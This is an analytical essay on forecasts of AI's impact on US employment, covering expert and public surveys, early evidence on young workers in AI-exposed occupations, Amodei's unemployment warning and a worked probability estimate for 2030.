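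Averaging helps because people's errors partly cancel out. If one person gives an event a 40% chance and another 80%, and it happens, their Brier scores are 0.36 and 0.04, which average 0.20. The average of their forecasts is 60%, which gets a better score of 0.16. Under this scoring rule, the average forecast never scores worse than the average of the individual scores. In the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, taking the median improved accuracy by about one standard deviation over individuals. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) reports that its AI system had to combine many runs to match superforecasters, because single runs were unstable.

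The Good Judgment Project also pushed its averages away from 50%. Squaring the odds, for example, turns 70% into 84%. This makes sense if several people each say 70% for different reasons, because their combined evidence is stronger than any one person's, but it is a mistake if they have all read the same article. No method of averaging can remove an error that everyone shares, and nearly everyone in the tournament expected AI to progress too slowly.

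Temperament seems to matter as well. In Tetlock's original study, experts who disliked leaving a question open were more overconfident about long-range forecasts in their own field and more reluctant to admit mistakes. Past forecasters of jobs included such people both among those certain that work would run out and among those certain that it never could.

### When a technology is new in kind

The most serious objection to base rates is that they fail when something has no real precedent. In the nineteenth century, railways created work for horses, which carried goods to and from the stations. A forecaster in 1900 could have concluded that new machines increased the demand for horses. But the number of horses and mules in the United States fell from about 26 million in the late 1910s to about three million by 1960. Leontief, whose 1984 study dealt with computers and employment, thought that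 demand for workers might fall in the same way.

Some evidence supports the objection. Superforecasters, who habitually use base rates, gave AI only a 2.3% chance of its gold-medal result. Professional economists have had a similar problem with inflation. Goodspeed found that they predicted it better than consumers from 1960 onwards, but only because of the periods when it was low and stable. Consumers did better when inflation was high or changing direction. However, consumers don't reliably spot such changes. Households, professionals and central bankers all made large errors between 2020 and 2024, according to the Chicago Fed's *Forecasting Inflation During the Pandemic* (2025).

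Tournaments may also reward the wrong skill, such as habitually betting on no change. In *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) accept that ordinary tournaments are poorly suited to extreme risks, where feedback is slow and short-run questions are a weak guide to the long run.

One reply is that people also called automation and the microprocessor new in kind, and mass technological unemployment did not follow. But the record is very short, with only four failed alarms even when we include those of the 1930s and 2010s. A standard rule from the mathematician Laplace, for someone who starts with no idea of the chance, adds one success and one failure to the record. This gives the next alarm a 1/6 chance of being right, or about 17%. The figure is only illustrative, since the four technologies differed and AI can already do far more than any of them. But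 it shows that four failed alarms are too few to justify near-certainty that a fifth will fail.

The objection is also stronger against some base rates than others. In recent years, predicting no change in AI's abilities would have been badly wrong, but extending the latest trend would have beaten most forecasters. Employment has so far followed its older patterns much more closely, partly because of the adoption lag. A forecaster can therefore expect AI to keep improving quickly and still start a jobs forecast from the historical record, as long as they revise it quickly when early signs such as falling job advertisements appear.

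## Current forecasts about AI and employment

Most older forecasts about machines and jobs lacked numbers, dates or probabilities. Current forecasts about AI are more specific, largely because Karger and colleagues asked economists, AI specialists, superforecasters and the public for figures that anyone can check in 2030 and 2050. Employment data now cover more than three years since ChatGPT appeared, so some early comparisons are possible.

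### Three scenarios for 2030

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026 and took respondents about eight hours. Here "AI specialists" means the survey's AI industry and policy professionals together. Respondents first estimated the chance that each of three descriptions would best match AI's abilities at the end of 2030. An ability counted only if AI was as cheap and reliable at it as people are today. The table shows group averages.

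| Scenario | Examples of what AI can do | Economists | AI specialists | Superforecasters | Public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | Half of the freelance software jobs that take a person a day; unload dishwashers in some homes | 39% | 38% | 45% | 41% |
| Moderate | Nearly all freelance software jobs that take five days; drive a taxi anywhere a person can | 47% | 46% | 42% | 41% |
| Rapid | Surpass all freelance software engineers, paralegals and clerical workers; help in any home or factory | 14% | 16% | 13% | 18% |

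The main survey's estimate for the rapid scenario may already be too low. In February 2026 the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asked a different sample the same question, and the median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, compared with 10% in the main survey. AI's mathematical results later that year would presumably raise the estimate further, though the scenario also requires robots that are far better than today's. However, the median forecast for labour force participation in 2050, assuming rapid progress, was 55% in both samples.

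The experts were also an unusual group. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts and got complete answers from 147, some of whom they later excluded. Only 35% of the economists worked in North America, although the questions were about the United States. Adjusting the economists' answers for region and experience made little difference.

### Forecasts of participation and unemployment

Respondents then forecast economic outcomes, first taking everything into account and then assuming each scenario. The labour force participation rate was 62.6% in January 2025. The table shows each group's median forecast.

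| Group | 2030 | 2030, rapid progress | 2050 | 2050, rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.3% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI specialists | 61.3% | 60.0% | 59.7% | 54.0% |
| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.2% | 60.0% | 58.0% |

(In their own summary, Karger and colleagues give 59.1% for economists in 2030 under rapid progress, from a slightly smaller set of answers.)

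The estimate that AI would cause about half of the fall in participation to 55% comes from comparing scenarios. Economists expected participation in 2050 to be 59.2% after slow AI progress and 55.0% after rapid progress. The 4.2-point difference is 60% of the seven-point fall from the February 2026 rate of 62%. It equals about 11 million of the country's 270 million adults, which Karger and colleagues round to ten million. They did not ask the economists how many jobs AI would remove.

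The result depends heavily on what would have happened anyway. The Congressional Budget Office, which makes projections for the US Congress, expects labour force participation to be about 62.2% in 2050. A rate of 55% would mean about 19 million fewer people in the labour force than under that projection.

Without assuming rapid AI progress, the economists forecast labor force participation of 58.3% in 2050, close to what extending the past trend gives without considering AI. Participation fell from 65.8% in January 2005 to 62.6% in January 2025, mostly because the population aged. At the same rate of decline, it would be 61.8% in 2030 and 58.6% in 2050.

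The 2030 result may not show which group forecast more accurately either. The groups' medians differ by only one point, and a recession could lower participation by that much. In February 2026 the participation rate was already 62.0%, the level that the median superforecaster and the median member of the public expected for 2030.

Unemployment forecasts were similarly mild. The last column below shows the level that the median respondent gave only a 10% chance of exceeding.

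| Group | Unemployment in 2030 | 2030, rapid progress | 10% chance of more than this in 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 5.0% | 6.0% | 7.8% |
| AI specialists | 4.8% | 7.0% | 8.3% |
| Superforecasters | 4.6% | 6.0% | 8.7% |
| Public | 4.3% | 5.4% | 6.5% |

The groups disagreed more about which jobs would remain. Business and analytical jobs made up 20.4% of the labour force in 2025. Assuming rapid progress, the median superforecaster expected this share to be 16% by 2050 and the median AI specialist expected 18%, while economists expected 20% and the public 22%. Economists expected robots to reduce the share of skilled trades and industrial jobs more, from 12.7% to 8%.

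In their written explanations, economists most often said that capable AI could leave the economy looking ordinary because new technology takes time to spread. They noted that electricity, cars and personal computers had taken decades to change productivity. Their median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 10% of working hours in 2030, up from about 3% in 2024, and with 40% in 2050. They also cited shortages of chips and energy, and new jobs for displaced workers, as reasons.

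The public gave the mildest forecasts, which is surprising because most people tell pollsters that AI will reduce the number of jobs. Karger and colleagues showed respondents a chart of past values, which probably kept many answers close to the current figure. Participation can also stay high while people move into worse jobs. Among the same members of the public, 57% supported a federal job guarantee, compared with 14% of economists. The public may have been more worried than its forecasts suggest, or it may have supported the policy for other reasons.

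### What the forecasters disagree about

Forecasts varied far more within each group than between groups. If AI progresses rapidly, the four groups' median forecasts for labor force participation in 2050 range from 54% to 58%. But the middle half of AI specialists gave answers between 44% and 61%, and the middle half of superforecasters between 36% and 60%.

Forecasts of employment can differ because people disagree about how capable AI will become or about how AI of a given capability will affect work. Suppose two economists both expect labor force participation of 50% if AI progresses rapidly and 60% otherwise, but one gives rapid progress a 5% chance and the other a 40% chance. Their average forecasts are 59.5% and 56%, and they differ only because the economists disagree about AI's progress. If both instead give rapid progress a 15% chance, but one expects participation of 60% in that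 case and the other expects 40%, they disagree only about AI's economic effects.

To measure the two kinds of disagreement, Karger and colleagues asked each person for a low, middle and high estimate, and fitted a range of possible outcomes to the answers. They pooled these ranges and split the total variance into four parts. The table shows the split for economists' forecasts of participation.

| Source of variance | 2030 | 2050 |
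|---|---|---|
| Each economist's own uncertainty about outcomes within a scenario | 85.2% | 56.7% |
| Disagreement between economists about outcomes within a scenario | 11.6% | 39.7% |
| Each economist's own uncertainty about which scenario will happen | 3.0% | 3.5% |
| Disagreement between economists about which scenario will happen | 0.2% | 0.2% |

Most of the variance in these figures comes from individual economists being very unsure of their own forecasts. Disagreement about AI's abilities accounts for very little of it.

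This contradicts a 2025 analysis by Tom Cunningham, who concluded that forecasters mostly agreed about the economics and disagreed about the AI. The findings may differ because they describe different people. Half of the economists in the survey put the chance of rapid progress between 7% and 20%, so their views of AI didn't vary enough to produce much disagreement. Someone who runs an AI company may consider rapid progress almost certain, or expect machines well beyond the rapid scenario. Two respondents could also picture different machines when they read the same description, and the method would count that as disagreement about economics. Karger and colleagues acknowledge this possibility but think the effect was small, because the respondents' explanations described broadly similar machines.

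### AI experts and the public in Pew's survey

Simpler questions produced a much larger gap between experts and the public. *How the U.S. Public and AI Experts View Artificial Intelligence* (McClain, Kennedy and colleagues, 2025) reports that 64% of US adults expected AI to lead to fewer jobs over the next twenty years, compared with 39% of AI experts. The Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 adults in August 2024 and 1,013 experts between August and October. Pew found the experts among authors and presenters at 21 AI conferences, and their answers represent only those who replied. By June 2026, Pew's figure for the public had risen to 71%.

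Experts and the public agreed about some occupations. About three-quarters of each group expected fewer cashiers, and about half or more of each expected fewer journalists, software engineers and factory workers. But 62% of experts expected fewer truck drivers, compared with 33% of the public.

Truck driving will be a good test because official statistics count the drivers, and because most experts and most of the public made different predictions about it. The experts may know more about self-driving technology, but people who made similar predictions in the 2010s underestimated how long regulation and safety concerns would delay it. The current forecast covers twenty years, so the experts could be right this time even if adoption is slow.

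A count of all jobs in 2044 will not settle Pew's main question, because population growth and ageing will affect the total too.

### Amodei's warning

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made the best-known pessimistic forecast. In an interview published in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* on 28 May 2025, he warned that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and raise unemployment to between 10% and 20% within one to five years. The deadline for this forecast therefore falls between May 2026 and May 2030.

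Unemployment was 4.1% in the summer of 2026, so the rise did not come within a year, the early end of Amodei's range, but his forecast can't be proved wrong until 2030. He also said only that this "could" happen and gave no probability, so if it doesn't happen, he can fairly say that he was describing a risk.

For unemployment to reach 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, by May 2030, about ten million more Americans would have to be out of work, or roughly 250,000 more each month from now on. That is possible, since unemployment rose from 5% to 10% in less than two years after the 2008 financial crisis began. But economists consider it unlikely, and even when they assumed rapid AI progress, their median forecast was a 10% chance of unemployment above 9.9% in 2030.

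Fortune (2026) reports that Amodei repeated the warning in a January 2026 essay, but that his framing has shifted. In July, Anthropic's head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. Both could be right, because McCrory was describing AI's effects so far and Amodei was making a forecast.

Other executives have made vaguer predictions. Sam Altman of OpenAI has predicted that "whole classes of jobs" will disappear, but he did not say which jobs or when, so nobody can judge the prediction's accuracy.

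| Due | Forecast | What would test it |
|---|---|---|
| By May 2030 | Amodei: unemployment of 10–20% | The monthly unemployment rate, and evidence that AI raised it |
| By May 2030 | Amodei: half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone | Payroll records by age and occupation, once someone defines "entry-level" |
| 2030 | Four groups: participation of 61–62% and unemployment of 4.3–5.0% | Official statistics |
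| 2036 | Clark Center economists: mostly uncertain about a substantial rise in unemployment | Very little, since most took no position |
| 2044 | 62% of AI experts and 33% of the public: fewer truck drivers | Official counts of drivers |
| 2050 | Four groups: participation of 58–60% | Official statistics |

### Young workers in exposed occupations

The evidence that best fits Amodei's warning is about people starting their careers. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow a fixed set of American firms from January 2021 to June 2026, with 3.5 to 5 million full-time workers each month. They sorted occupations into five groups by exposure score and compared employment in each group with its level in November 2022, when ChatGPT was released.

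Between 2022 and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and grew by about 10% in the other three. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than it would have been if it had kept pace with the others. By the same measure, the shortfall was 15% in July 2025.

Older workers had no comparable gap. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing more of them. The losses were concentrated in occupations where people mainly use AI to do tasks for them, while employment was flat or rising where AI mainly helps people with their work.

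Total employment in the sample still grew by 6%, and even in the most exposed fifth of occupations it grew by 4%. A large loss for young workers can easily go unnoticed in national figures. If three million young Americans would otherwise have had jobs in exposed occupations, a 19% shortfall would be 570,000 jobs, about a third of 1% of US employment.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues do not attribute the whole gap to AI. The gap shrinks when they account for the education an occupation requires, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's records. Exposed and less exposed occupations had also diverged at times before ChatGPT, especially around the pandemic. The sample contains too many large firms and leaves out firms that opened or closed during the period.

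Some other explanations, however, fit poorly. The gap remains when technology firms and computer occupations are excluded, so it is not just a slump in software. It has kept widening long after interest rates peaked, so high rates do not explain it well. Exposed occupations had also returned to roughly their pre-pandemic position by November 2022, which makes it harder to explain the later fall as a correction after too much hiring.

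### Evidence from Denmark and the wider economy

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard compared employers that had adopted generative AI with those that had not. They linked surveys of about 25,000 Danish workers in eleven occupations exposed to AI to official records of pay and hours. In the first version of their study, in May 2025, they ruled out average effects larger than 1% on earnings or hours. According to Karger and colleagues, they also found a fall in early-career employment similar to the one in the United States, but it was not strongly linked to whether a firm had adopted AI.

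The Danish result counts against the simplest explanation, in which firms buy AI and then stop hiring beginners. But Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out problems with such comparisons. Firms that adopt AI differ from others in many ways, researchers measure adoption poorly, and a firm can stop hiring because it expects to use AI later. The result makes it less likely that AI explains all of the fall, but AI may still explain part of it.

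In 2025, Martha Gimbel and colleagues at Yale's Budget Lab and the Brookings Institution measured how far the mix of occupations across the US labour market had changed since ChatGPT appeared. They compared this with the change over the same number of months after earlier technologies arrived. The mix had changed only about one percentage point more than during the early spread of the internet, and part of the change began before ChatGPT. This is good evidence against a sudden upheaval, but the method would not detect changes within an occupation, such as a firm replacing its 23-year-old programmers with 40-year-old ones.

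Hartley and colleagues also found no statistically significant change in job postings or layoffs in exposed occupations. Scott Davis of the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas found in a 2026 analysis that employment in highly exposed sectors had lagged behind the rest of the economy since late 2022, while wages in those sectors had not fallen. Wages should eventually fall if employers simply want less of this labour, but average pay may rise at firms that keep experienced staff and hire fewer beginners.

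### Which forecasts fit the evidence

Nearly every group expected little change in total employment by now, so the steady totals can't show which group understands AI best. They are evidence mainly against predictions that employment would collapse within a year or two of ChatGPT's release, and against the early end of Amodei's range.

The data on young workers match the direction of Amodei's warning but not yet its size. The shortfall grew by four points in the eleven months to June 2026. At that pace, it would reach about 36% by May 2030, well short of half. The shortfall would have to grow faster for Amodei to be right, and it could if AI agents take over longer tasks.

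Economists' median forecast was that unemployment among people aged 20 to 24 would rise from 7.9% in 2025 to 9.5% in 2030, or to 11% if AI progressed rapidly. AI specialists expected 14% in the rapid case. Youth unemployment may show which group is more accurate sooner than total unemployment does, but the rate could stay low if young people who can't find office jobs work in shops or stay in education.

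There is also weak evidence against the economists' forecasts for occupations. Karger and colleagues asked the economists which occupations would grow by 2030 and found no relationship between their answers and the occupations' AI exposure scores. In ADP's records, however, the most exposed occupations have grown somewhat more slowly than the rest. The difference is small across all ages, and Karger and colleagues collected only a few answers for each occupation.

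None of this evidence tests the forecasts for 2050 or those that assume rapid progress. It covers employers that had little time to adopt AI, and systems much less capable than those in the rapid scenario.

### What each group stands to gain

Amodei's company, Anthropic, sells AI to employers, so his warning that AI could do half of all entry-level office work also implies that its product is powerful, which may appeal to investors. But such warnings also invite regulation and public anger, which gives a developer an equally obvious reason to deny that its product destroys jobs. Amodei has warned of job losses while Anthropic's head of economics has offered reassurance, so commercial interest alone doesn't explain what people at the company say. Commercial interest is still a reason to give more weight to their data than to their predictions, and to prefer data that outsiders can check.

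Developers also influence the independent research. Brynjolfsson and colleagues mainly use exposure scores from a team that included OpenAI researchers, and they use Anthropic's records to distinguish AI that replaces work from AI that assists it. Their main result, the fall in young workers' employment, also holds with exposure scores from other sources, so the reliance on developers is a bigger concern for the distinction between replacing and assisting work.

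Economists have a professional reason to be cautious about predicting mass unemployment. Past predictions of it are famous failures, and an economist who wrongly predicts a normal decade will be wrong along with many others. Superforecasters care about accuracy, but they built their reputations on questions that were settled within a year or so, and a forecast for 2050 will have little effect on their standing. Members of the public lose nothing by giving a pollster a gloomy answer, and some may do so to express dislike of AI.

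Because the outcomes were years away, Karger and colleagues could not remove these influences by paying for accuracy. Instead, they paid forecasters by the hour or with a flat fee, and gave prizes for the best written explanations. The prizes probably encouraged careful thought, but a well-argued forecast can still be wrong. Open Philanthropy, which has long funded work on the dangers of AI, paid for the research. Most of the forecasts were undramatic, so the funding gives little reason to distrust them.

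### A worked estimate for May 2030

To estimate roughly how likely AI is to raise US unemployment to 10% or more by May 2030, a forecaster needs a base rate and adjustments for AI's abilities and the lag in adoption.

1. Four earlier alarms about mass technological unemployment failed. Laplace's rule then gives a 17% chance, or odds of 1 to 5, that the present alarm eventually proves right.
2. AI can already do a wider range of work than earlier machines, and it is improving faster than most forecasters expected. Suppose this triples the odds, to 3 to 5. The chance rises to 37.5%.
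3. Employers need time to adopt AI. If mass unemployment is coming and is equally likely to arrive at any time in the next 25 years, only about 15% of that chance falls before May 2030. The result is 37.5% × 0.15, or about 6%.

The second and third steps are guesses, so the table shows how the answer changes with other assumptions.

| Effect of AI's abilities on the odds | 5% of the chance falls before May 2030 | 15% | 40% |
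|---|---|---|---|
| None, because AI is like earlier machines | 0.8% | 2.5% | 6.7% |
| Three times higher | 1.9% | 5.6% | 15% |
| Ten times higher | 3.3% | 10% | 27% |

Someone who expects very capable AI and fast adoption could reasonably estimate 27%. To reach 50%, a person who multiplies the odds by ten would also have to place three-quarters of the probability before May 2030. That is hard to justify when economists expect AI to assist with only a tenth of working hours in 2030. But workers have adopted chatbots quickly, so the slowest assumption about adoption also looks wrong.

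The deadline affects which assumption matters most. By 2050, nearly all of the 25 years will have passed, so the adoption lag hardly matters. The three rows give about 16%, 35% and 63%, and the estimate depends almost entirely on how different AI is from earlier machines. A forecaster can therefore think Amodei is probably wrong about 2030 and still take the risk very seriously.

New evidence should also change the estimate. If a growing shortfall of young workers is twice as likely when mass unemployment is coming by 2030 as it is otherwise, seeing one would raise the estimate from 5.6% to about 11%. But steady total employment in 2026 is evidence against mass unemployment by 2030. If it is half as likely when mass unemployment is coming as it is otherwise, the estimate returns to 5.6%. The estimate should rise sharply if the fall in hiring spread to workers in their thirties, or if total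 employment in exposed occupations began to shrink quickly.

Unemployment could also reach 10% without AI. It has done so three times since 1948, in the early 1980s, 2009 and 2020. At that rate, the chance of it happening again by May 2030 is about 12%, roughly twice the middle estimate for AI. If it does happen, whoever scores Amodei's forecast should check whether job losses were concentrated in the occupations where employers used AI most or also affected builders and waiters.
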